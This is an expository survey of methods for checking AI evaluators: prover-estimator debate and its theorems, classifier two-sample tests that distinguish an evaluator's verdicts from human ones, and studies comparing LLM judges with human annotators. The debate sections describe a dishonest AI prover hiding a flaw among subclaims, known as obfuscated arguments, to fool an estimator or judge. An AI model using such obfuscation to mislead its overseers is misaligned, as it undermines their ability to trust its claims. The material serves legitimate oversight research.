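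| Stage | Honest estimator | Denies the claim and stays consistent | Denies the claim, then is honest about the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Splitting | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Human judgment | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

The estimator saves 0.05 at the start by denying a true claim and loses 0.20 later. The weights have to grow so that the later loss always exceeds the earlier saving.

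### The prover as the distinguisher

Now suppose the prover is the dishonest one. It defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can do better than guess which. In ordinary debate, the opponent would have to pick one subclaim, and would pick a true one nine times out of ten.

The estimator can instead give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator gives probability only to combinations in which exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The prover must now choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too low or too high. Ignoring the weight, a prover that says "too low" gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high".

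With q subclaims, the estimator is off by only 1/q on a true one. If the prover hides a possible flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to 1/q². The prover can gain more only if it knows something about where the flaw is. If it knew that the false subclaim was among the first five of ten, it could pick one of those five, claim that the estimator's 0.9 was too high, and gain 0.10 on average. An estimator given the same information would have assigned those five a probability of 0.8 and the others 1.

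Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general argument with a version of outcome indistinguishability. An item is now a question together with the current claim, its earlier probability and its subclaims. The verdict is a list of q answers, one for each subclaim, and the estimator supplies a probability distribution over such lists. The estimator passes at tolerance δ if every distinguisher has an advantage below δ in telling lists of correct answers from lists drawn from that distribution. Each distinguisher is a small computation that may query the prover's strategy a few times. It also receives the estimator's probabilities for the item, which makes this the sample-access level.

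Human judgment directly supplies the correct answers only for the smallest claims. The correct answer for every larger claim is whatever the answers to its subclaims imply. So nobody has given most of the answers the estimator has to match, and people could give them only by working through the entire argument.

The proof starts with an estimator that gives all combinations equal probability and corrects it repeatedly until it is suitable, much as Dwork and colleagues do. Their earlier construction for many outcomes produces an evaluator whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. For debaters that are neural networks, this logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. The size of the new estimator doesn't depend on the number of distinguishers, but it grows with the square of the number of outcomes.

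Nobody could carry out these corrections, because each one requires the correct answers to the hard subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator of bounded size exists. In practice, training would have to find that estimator using the rewards.

### Soundness

The soundness theorem limits what a prover can earn by giving wrong answers. For any prover strategy and any η above 0, there is an estimator against which

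prover's average reward ≤ Pr[prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η

Each round contributes little to the reward because the prover can't distinguish the estimator's answers from correct ones. Replacing the drawn answers with correct ones changes the prover's average reward by less than δ. With correct answers, the conclusion equals the truth about the current claim. The previous round's probabilities also passed, so the prover can't tell on average whether they are too high or too low, and this part of its reward is below δ too. Each round therefore adds less than 2δ to the average reward. That leaves the opening reward. By the same reasoning, the prover's answer matches the drawn yes or no about as often as it matches the truth.

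The estimator in this theorem is a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where n is the length of the question in bits, and every gate may consult the prover. There are 2^q combinations of answers, so the proof may need on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. Each correction updates all 2^q probabilities, and writing out the whole distribution adds another factor of 2^q. The factor d² appears because η has to cover all d rounds.

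Soundness doesn't depend on the quality of the prover's argument. It holds even if the prover chooses subclaims that neither side can evaluate.

### Stability and completeness

A limit on dishonest rewards is useful only if an honest prover can earn more. This part of the proof needs a further condition on the argument, called ρ-stability. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims of a claim, and let z′ be drawn in any way that makes each single answer wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε above 0,

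Pr[z′ implies a different conclusion from z] ≤ ρ · ε

The paper's example is a majority of studies. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong before the majority disappears. A dishonest estimator that makes each supporting study wrong with probability ε can therefore overturn the majority with probability at most 4ε, so ρ = 4. By the same calculation, ρ would be 2.25 if nine tenths of the studies supported the drug and 11 if 55% did.

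If the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ = q. No split can be worse, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one answer changes.

The completeness theorem also requires that the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that its argument could lead to. If each condition holds for a share 1 − γ of the questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them

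honest prover's average reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

against an estimator of any size. The honest prover always names the direction of the truth and picks the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest off. Stability ensures that an estimator which was wrong about a claim by some amount must either be wrong about some subclaim by at least 1/ρ of that amount or contradict itself. The weights grow by the same factor ρ, so the smaller error costs just as much in the next round.

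The 2026 correction changes the definition of stability. In the first version, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability that could depend on the earlier subclaims being true, and the definition limited errors in these conditional probabilities. This made the main theorem wrong. The new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it by instead limiting the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

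The fix also changed which arguments count as stable. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrated the first definition with an estimator that assigns every subclaim a probability of 90% and should then assign the main claim, for example, 95%. Under the new definition with ρ = 4, a main claim supported by such subclaims might have a probability of only 60%. The new definition allows errors to grow from the subclaims to the main claim, but the guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ increases.

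### The equilibrium result

Together the two theorems describe what training should produce if it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the debate as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The prover must commit first because the proof builds the estimator by using the prover's strategy against itself.

At every approximate equilibrium of this game, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. An honest prover earns a reward of at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), while one that answers a fraction γ of the questions incorrectly earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) plus small error terms. If γ were 5ε or more, the prover could therefore earn more by being honest.

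The conditions are strict. The prover must be able to answer the subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, and the argument must be stable on all but the same fraction. To guarantee more than 90% correct answers with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, each condition may fail on at most one question in 12,800. The players' rewards must also be within 1/12,800 of the best possible. Training with a noisy reward is unlikely to get that close, although it might still produce a mostly honest prover.

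The paper suggests that developers can check whether training has worked from the prover's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if no suitable argument is available. But a high reward is good evidence of correct answers only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a dishonest prover can also get a high reward against a weak estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

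### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees are averages over a given distribution of questions. A prover could be right on 95% of questions and wrong on every question about one rare disease, and the theorem would still hold at ε = 0.01. The guarantees also don't cover questions from a different distribution. The judge may fail to identify the better side in a single debate, because the reward in each debate depends partly on chance.

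The number of subclaims must stay small. For q = 12 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. The equilibrium result also requires η ≤ ε/ρ^(d+1), so the bound on the estimator's size grows with the number of rounds roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full argument has about q^d statements. The bound therefore grows more slowly than the full argument only if q is larger than ρ². With ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims, and 2^(3q) then exceeds 10¹⁵. These are upper bounds, and an estimator that works in practice may be far smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small it can be.

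The saving in human effort is easier to obtain. Each debate ends in a human judgment, and if debaters pick subclaims at random, finding a single flaw takes about q^d debates. The new protocol gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. With q = 12 subclaims, ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, that is 64 debates instead of 1,728.

When ρ = q, this advantage disappears, so the protocol offers little for long chains of reasoning in which every step must be right. The paper suggests checking mathematical steps with the proof language Lean and reserving the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Most practical arguments probably mix mathematical steps with uncertain evidence, and nobody knows how many have a stable version that a prover could find.

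### Objections and replies

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes, who ran the human debates with Christiano, praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and doubted that the protocol solves the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as accepting good arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest arguments that are long and fragile.

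Irving agreed with her assessment. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why the result shouldn't count for more, since many people had thought obfuscation threatened soundness too. The 2026 abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem, although the title still refers to avoiding it. Barnes's criticism seems right about the original problem. The theorem protects an estimator against an argument whose flaw nobody can find, but it doesn't help an honest prover whose only argument is fragile.

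Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition at the time ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised definition allows these arguments but gives the prover very little reward for them. Irving added that the prover must also know the answers to its subclaims. Without this requirement, one could use algebra to rewrite a problem so that it had plenty of independent evidence, all of it too hard for the prover to evaluate.

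A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. The theorem excludes this case by letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy. Irving's practical version uses the same or similar models for both roles and lets the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context. He conceded that a much stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't answer. A developer who wanted a small, cheap model to check a large one would face this problem.

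The theorem treats human judgment as an oracle, a source that returns an answer whenever someone asks, and defines the correct answers as the ones the oracle returns. One objection is that some AI reasoning may have no version that humans can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so if a widely held thesis about computation is correct, one can imitate the other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. The post admits that even this increase could make the human version far too long to write, which is why debate explores only part of it.

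Charlie Steiner objected that people may make systematic errors. Suppose they tend to believe claims with a positive tone and doubt claims with a negative one. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can choose their tone. The estimator could try to predict the biased judgments, but those judgments may contradict each other, and the prover could then win by pointing out the contradiction.

In the revised protocol, a fixed rule checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent, and people judge only the last claim. This keeps biased judgment out of the consistency check, but it can still enter at the main place, the judging of the last claim. If confident summaries of drug trials impress people, the protocol will reward a prover for calling those trials favourable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of carrying out a huge computation made up of human judgments, and that with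 biased judges the full computation may already be unsafe. He called this a big issue and hoped for protocols that can withstand some kinds of systematic error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how one might argue that an AI system is safe, accordingly lists good human input as a requirement separate from debate and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

The first version of the paper included a method for making arguments stable. It took a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, so that the chance of a wrong conclusion fell rapidly as evidence was added. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that its author says no debate researcher has checked, argues that if all the evidence relies on the same mistaken assumption, it fails together, and adding more doesn't help. If errors have a correlation of even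 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

The revision drops this method, and its definition of stability already allows for the worst possible correlation between trials. If all the trials share a flaw with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability ε, which is within the permitted 4ε. The objection still matters to anyone who hopes to make errors much less likely by asking the prover for more evidence.

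### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator, in what they describe as the first complete experiment of this kind. Both players started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long passages. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, for up to 100 iterations.

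Neither player improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its squared error fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

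Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's rewards don't necessarily lead to strategies that models can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence for the claim about scale is weak. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy judgments among the study's limitations, and a prover that can't split a question sensibly doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge models' answers about the subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it only through the debate and has a person judge the last claim. The experiment contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol can handle obfuscated arguments.

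Irving thinks that most debate experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require that they reach the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau has proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could then offer a correct but unusual proof, and the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, where it is unclear what would count as independent evidence.

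## Statistical tests that try to tell evaluator from human

An auditor can check a finished evaluator without knowing how it was built. She needs items with human verdicts that its developers didn't use, and a way to sample verdicts from its scores. She then trains a program to tell the sampled verdicts from the human ones and measures how well it does on new items.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe this method for any two collections of samples. Applied to an evaluator, it has five steps:

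1. Mark items with human verdicts 0 and an equal number of items with drawn verdicts 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the two kinds of verdict don't differ, the accuracy on n test cases varies around 1/2 with a variance of 1/(4n). If they do differ, the classifier is a distinguisher with

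accuracy = 1/2 + advantage / 2

In the worked population, the best classifier that uses only length has an advantage of 0.20 against the constant evaluator, so its accuracy is 60%. On 1,000 test cases, that is more than six standard deviations above chance.

The auditor has to divide a limited number of verdicts between training and testing. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. Ramdas and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, found that measuring accuracy, though an indirect way to compare two distributions, works surprisingly well in one simple case. When two bell-shaped distributions differ only in their averages, a standard linear classifier detects the difference at the best possible rate. Verdicts on free text are much less orderly, so the result is only mildly reassuring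 for them.

### A test with a tolerance

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* adapts the method to outcome indistinguishability. No evaluator is perfect, so the test allows some separation between the distributions of human and drawn verdicts. Its null hypothesis is that this separation is below a tolerance δ, and it rejects the evaluator only if the data contradict that hypothesis.

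The distinguisher gives each item and verdict a rating between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the verdict was drawn. The auditor compares every human case in the test data with every drawn case. T is the share of comparisons in which the drawn case has the higher rating, with ties broken at random. T estimates the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, and is about 1/2 for a useless distinguisher and 1 for a perfect one. The separation is the AUC of the best possible distinguisher, minus 1/2.

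The separation is at least half the largest advantage that any distinguisher could have, and at most that full advantage. A separation above 0.05 therefore means that some distinguisher has an advantage above 0.05. For the constant evaluator and distinguishers that see only length, the separation is 0.10, half the advantage of 0.20.

At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the evaluator if

√n · (T − 1/2 − δ) / σ > 1.645

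where n is the number of test items and σ is an estimate of the variability of T. No trained distinguisher can have a higher AUC than the best possible one, so a poor distinguisher doesn't lead to false rejections. It only makes the test less likely to notice a bad evaluator.

The auditor uses each item twice, once with its human verdict and once with a verdict drawn from the evaluator, so she doesn't need a second set of items. The item then carries no information about whether its verdict is human, and the distinguisher has to rely on how verdicts relate to items. If she also gives the distinguisher the evaluator's score for each item, she is testing at the sample-access level.

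In the simplest version, the auditor trains the distinguisher on half of the items and tests it on the other half. Cross-fitting makes better use of the verdicts. The auditor splits the items into, for example, five parts, trains a distinguisher on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as test data. Each distinguisher learns from 80% of the items, and every item is used in the test.

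Cross-fitting makes the margin of error harder to justify, because every item is test data for one distinguisher and training data for the other four, so the five results are not independent. The paper proves that a normal approximation still holds if training is stable, meaning that replacing one training item changes the ratings by slightly less than 1/√n. With methods that average over the data, the ratings typically change by about 1/n, well within the limit. With an unstable method, a few items could shift several distinguishers at once. The true margin of error might then be larger than the calculated one, and the auditor could reject good evaluators too often. A single split doesn't require stable training.

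The test also works for grades or categories, because the distinguisher still has only two possible answers, human or drawn. The paper presents it as the only known test of this kind with a rigorous guarantee for more than two categories.

### The experiments

The first simulations used items with 200 random features and approval probabilities from a logistic formula. When the evaluator's scores equalled the true probabilities, the test should have rejected the evaluator in about 5% of runs. In 500 runs at each sample size (1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items), the single-split version rejected it in 4.4% to 5.4% of runs and the cross-fitted version in 3.6% to 5.2%.

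To measure how often the test detects a bad evaluator, the authors reversed the sign of every weight in the formula. Cross-fitting detected the fault more often than the single split at every sample size, and both did better than an earlier test called GRASP. However, a reversed evaluator is easy to detect. The largest possible advantage was about 0.69, so the simulation provides little evidence about how well the test would detect an advantage of 0.05.

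In another simulation, only five of the 200 features mattered. A distinguisher designed to ignore irrelevant features beat both ordinary logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. An auditor with a good idea of where an evaluator might fail can therefore detect more from the same verdicts.

*GRASP* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) describes a test that converts each human verdict into a random number. For an item with score p, the test picks a number between 0 and p if the human approved and between p and 1 if not. If the scores are the true probabilities of approval, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test sorts them into bins and checks whether the counts are too uneven for the chosen tolerance. One version is valid for any number of verdicts, whereas the 2026 test relies on a large-sample approximation.

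The simplest version of GRASP has a serious flaw, because it cannot tell any calibrated evaluator from humans. In the worked population, humans approve half of all answers. With the constant evaluator, half of the numbers are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1. This makes them perfectly even overall, so the test detects nothing. Javanmard and Mehrabi acknowledge that part of the distance can remain hidden however many bins the test uses. Their separate test for a perfect fit can train a model to predict the numbers from the items, which would detect the constant evaluator.

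The 2026 paper also tested three classifiers on two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each classifier was trained on 10,000 images, and the test used the other 60,000, with XGBoost as the distinguisher. The table gives, for each classifier, the smallest tolerance at which the test did not reject it.

| Classifier | Digits: accuracy | Digits: smallest tolerance | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: smallest tolerance |
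|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 95% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 95% | 0.014 | 87% | 0.021 |

The random forest and XGBoost are equally accurate on digits, but labels drawn from the random forest are much easier to distinguish from the real ones. A likely reason is that random forests spread their probabilities too widely. If a forest gives the right digit a probability of 0.7, its top choice is correct, but 30% of its drawn labels are wrong.

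The paper concludes that XGBoost fits the data better. That may be true, but XGBoost was also the distinguisher, and it could have missed the same patterns in both roles. The smallest tolerance, 0.014, is only a lower confidence limit on the separation, so the true separation could be much larger.

### How many verdicts a test needs

Suppose the auditor has one fixed distinguisher that outputs 1 about half of the time, and wants to detect an advantage of 0.05. She tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of success. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives

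(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

human verdicts, and as many drawn ones. The two terms of 0.25 are the variances of the distinguisher's output on human and on drawn verdicts.

If she can see the scores, she can remove the second term. On an item with score p(x), the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 on a drawn verdict is

p(x) · D(x, 1) + (1 − p(x)) · D(x, 0)

She can calculate this for each item and average the results, which removes the noise from the random draws. About 785 human verdicts are then enough. If she can only obtain drawn verdicts, drawing ten per item reduces the number of human verdicts needed to about 860. Either way, halving the advantage she wants to detect quadruples the number of human verdicts she needs.

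Trying more distinguishers on the same verdicts increases the risk that one of them succeeds by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of distinguishers.

| Distinguishers tried | Human verdicts, drawing once per item | Human verdicts, calculating exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 785 |
| 100 | 3,740 | 1,870 |
| 10,000 | 5,850 | 2,920 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,920 | 3,960 |

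Testing a million distinguishers takes only about five times as many verdicts as testing one, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. Training a distinguisher on separate data avoids the correction for multiple tests, since only the trained one is tested. Training also establishes which of the two rates should be higher, so a one-sided test is enough. This reduces the requirement from 1,570 verdicts to about 1,240, not counting those used for training.

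### What a pass means

A test of equality favours developers who collect little data, since an evaluator can pass simply because the auditor has too few verdicts. With 100 human verdicts and exact calculation, a distinguisher whose true advantage is 0.05 gives a significant result only about 17% of the time. With a million verdicts, the same test would almost always reject an evaluator for an advantage of 0.002, which few users would care about.

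Adding a tolerance solves the second problem but not the first. The null hypothesis of the 2026 test is that the separation is below δ, so a rejection is good evidence against the evaluator, but a pass may only mean that the distinguisher was weak or the sample small. To show that an evaluator meets the standard, the auditor has to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the advantage is at least ε, and accept the evaluator only if an upper confidence limit on the advantage is below ε.

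The number of verdicts this takes depends on how good the evaluator is. If a distinguisher's true advantage is zero, about 860 verdicts give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.05. If the true advantage is 0.04, the evaluator still meets the standard, but the same chance of showing this requires about 15,500 verdicts.

With several distinguishers, the auditor can accept the evaluator only if every upper limit is below ε. She can leave each limit at the 95% level, because if any distinguisher's true advantage is ε or more, the evaluator must still pass that distinguisher's test. But a good evaluator has more chances to fail by bad luck. With 100 distinguishers whose true advantages are all zero, about 2,240 verdicts give at least an 80% chance of passing.

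These limits apply only to the distinguishers that the auditor tried. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell LLM judges' scores from human ones in groups of four judgments. On ANTIQUE, a dataset about how well documents answer open-ended questions, the small language model RoBERTa reached an AUC of only 0.57, and adding the documents' text didn't help. A simpler program that received measurements of length, readability and style along with the scores reached 0.93. An auditor who had tried only RoBERTa might have concluded that the judges were almost indistinguishable from people.

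Li and colleagues used the scores that the LLM judges gave, rather than verdicts drawn from probabilities, so a judge could also be detected because its scores were too consistent. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences between two answers, merging the six preference grades into two lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, from 72.9% to 57.7%. A judge that passes with yes-or-no verdicts may therefore still fail with finer grades. Li and colleagues also found that larger models were generally harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family.

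When items never repeat and nothing is known about the population, an auditor can't cover every possible distinguisher by estimating how far the scores are from the true probabilities. Barber (2020) proves this in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* If every item has a true probability of 0.5, a method that gives valid 95% confidence intervals for the true probability in every population must produce intervals with an average length of at least 0.95, however many verdicts it uses. This is because it can't rule out that half of the items are certain to win approval and the other half are certain to fail.

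A second human verdict on each item gets around this. If two raters, chosen at random from the same panel, independently give verdicts y₁ and y₂, then

average of (y₁ − p(x)) · (y₂ − p(x)) = average of (p*(x) − p(x))²

The square root of the right-hand side is at least as large as the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities, so it is an upper limit on the advantage of every distinguisher that sees one verdict. But even if the scores were exactly right and all close to 0.5, the auditor would need about 62,000 items with two verdicts each for an 80% chance of bringing that limit below 0.05.

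## Studies that compare LLM judges with human annotators

As Calderon, Reichart and Dror point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), many studies that use LLM judges don't check whether the judges agree with people. Most of the others report the LLM's accuracy against a majority vote, a correlation or a similar figure, but nobody has established how high that figure must be. They propose a fixed rule that an LLM may replace human annotators if it represents the group's opinions about as well as the group's members do.

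### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test needs at least three people who label the same items. In most cases 50 to 100 items are enough. It has five steps:

1. The researcher sets one annotator aside and keeps the labels that the others gave.
2. On each item, she counts how many of the others agree with the LLM and how many agree with the annotator she set aside. The higher count wins, and equal counts are a tie.
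3. She calculates the LLM's advantage probability, which is the share of items on which the LLM wins or ties. She calculates the annotator's share in the same way.
4. She uses a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's share is significantly above the annotator's share minus a tolerance ε.
5. She repeats this for every annotator. The LLM's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, and it passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

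For grades, closeness replaces exact agreement. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected proportion of false wins among all wins to 5%.

The advantage probability is unrelated to a distinguisher's advantage. ε, which also has a different meaning here, is an allowance for the cost of human work, so an LLM can pass while representing the group slightly worse than a person does. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is one-sided, because an LLM can't fail by agreeing with the group too well.

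The study applied the test to six LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The table shows the LLM with the highest average advantage probability on each of the five datasets with fixed categories. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | Two annotators agree | Best LLM | LLM matches the majority | Winning rate | Advantage probability |
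|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 33% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39% | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| LGBTeen: quality of emotional support | 4 experts | 69% | GPT-4o | 63% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench: better of two conversations | 3 experts | 66% | GPT-4o | 68% | 0 | 0.77 |
| Framing: questions about climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 79% | GPT-4o | 80% | 1 | 0.92 |
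| CEBaB-A: opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 0.9 | 0.94 |

At least one LLM passed on nine of the ten datasets, though on one of the nine, SummEval, none passed without solved examples in the prompt. No LLM passed on MT-Bench. Its experts labelled about 82 items each, and most items had only two labels, so setting one expert aside usually left only one other expert's label for comparison. The failure may therefore partly reflect a lack of data.

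The LLM's pass on WAX is weak evidence in the other direction. The LLM matched the majority on only 39% of items, but the crowd workers rarely agreed with each other either. When annotators are unreliable and there are many categories (WAX has 16), the LLM and the annotator often both disagree with everyone else. The test counts this as a tie, and Calderon and colleagues confirmed in simulations that such ties make passing easier. They recommend a smaller ε for unreliable annotators and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree, because otherwise someone could get an LLM through the test by hiring poor annotators.

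The results depend heavily on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the LLMs, which passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. Saying that an LLM passed therefore means little without giving the value of ε and the reason for choosing it.

An LLM's success also varied within datasets. In a dataset of students' descriptions of skin lesion photographs, the LLMs passed for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In LGBTeen, they all passed for sensitivity and all failed for four of the other nine questions. A distinguisher restricted to one feature or question could find such differences even when an average over the whole dataset hides them.

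### The optimal judge

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the annotators' majority label has an advantage probability of 1. If the excluded annotator also gave the majority label, the two tie. If the annotator gave a different label, excluding them removes one vote for that label and none for the majority label, so the judge wins.

A judge that reproduces the majority vote doesn't behave like an individual annotator. In the worked population, suppose that the probability of approval depends only on length and that three raters judge every answer independently. Each rater approves 70% of the short answers, but the majority approves 78.4% of them. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on approved short answers and rejected long ones therefore has an advantage of 0.084 against the majority judge. With nine raters, the majority approves 90% of short answers, and the advantage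 rises to 0.20.

The next table compares this judge with two others. One approves every short answer and rejects every long one, like the hard evaluator in the earlier comparison. It agrees with a rater 70% of the time, while two raters agree with each other 58% of the time. The other uses the graded evaluator's scores as probabilities, approving short answers 70% of the time and long ones 30% of the time. The last column gives the largest advantage a distinguisher can achieve when it sees the length and one verdict.

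| Judge | Judge's advantage probability | Rater's advantage probability | Largest distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three raters | 1 | 0.79 | 0.084 |
| Approves short answers, rejects long ones | 0.973 | 0.853 | 0.30 |
| Draws verdicts from 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0 |

Readers can check the second row using the short answers. The judge loses only if all three raters reject the answer, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. It wins if the rater set aside rejects the answer and the other two approve it, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147.

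The judge that no distinguisher can separate from a rater has the lowest advantage probability of the three. It is effectively a fourth rater, so it wins and loses equally often. With a tolerance of ε = 0.2, it needs about 38 items for an 80% chance of beating any given rater, before the correction for multiple tests. With ε = 0.1, it needs about 150. With ε = 0, it would almost always fail, but the judge that treats a 70% majority as unanimous would pass if there were enough items.

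The test suits a researcher who needs one label per item, for example to decide which articles mention a conflict, because she is right to prefer the majority label to a random person's. But she can't use those labels to estimate approval rates.

The optimal judge gives each answer its average grade. If half of the raters grade an answer 1 and the other half grade it 5, this judge grades it 3, which no rater did. A distinguisher that checks for 3s would immediately tell the judge's grade from a rater's.

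Very uneven labels cause another problem. In SummEval, experts graded summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For consistency with the source article, 89% of the grades were 5, so a judge that answered 5 every time without reading anything would pass. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on any grade below 5 would have an advantage of 0.11 against it. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, had an advantage probability of 0.87 for consistency because it gave mostly fives, while the other LLMs had about 0.45. To address this, Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the rarity of its majority label, so that every grade counts equally.

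The other LLMs gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Checking for a 5 would therefore distinguish them from the experts with an advantage of nearly 0.6. Adding four solved examples to the prompt brought their grades closer to the experts' distribution, and two LLMs then passed on SummEval. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases.

### Agreement that is too high

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA test whether an LLM stands out when it joins a group of human annotators. They describe this as a Turing test for judges. An LLM can stand out by agreeing with people too much as well as too little.

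Han and colleagues tested 54 LLMs, 43 of them open models, on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before they reply. Three experts compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each LLM did the same twice, with the two texts in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the results.

An LLM first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 did. Correlation doesn't detect a judge that scores everything too harshly by the same amount, so the second step used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

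kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For pairs of experts it averaged 0.801. The second step turns an LLM's average kappa with the experts into a z-score:

z = (LLM's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call an LLM human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and super-consistent if z is above 1. Of the 36 LLMs, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent LLMs could either be more reliable or tend to oversimplify difficult cases.

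In the worked population, super-consistency indicates oversimplification. Two raters agree on 58% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, so their kappa is 0.16. The judge that approves every short answer and rejects every long one has a kappa of 0.40 with each rater and would count as super-consistent. The judge that approves short answers with probability 0.7 and long ones with probability 0.3 has a kappa of 0.16 with each rater, the same as another person would. On this point, the second step is closer to outcome indistinguishability than the Alternative Annotator Test is.

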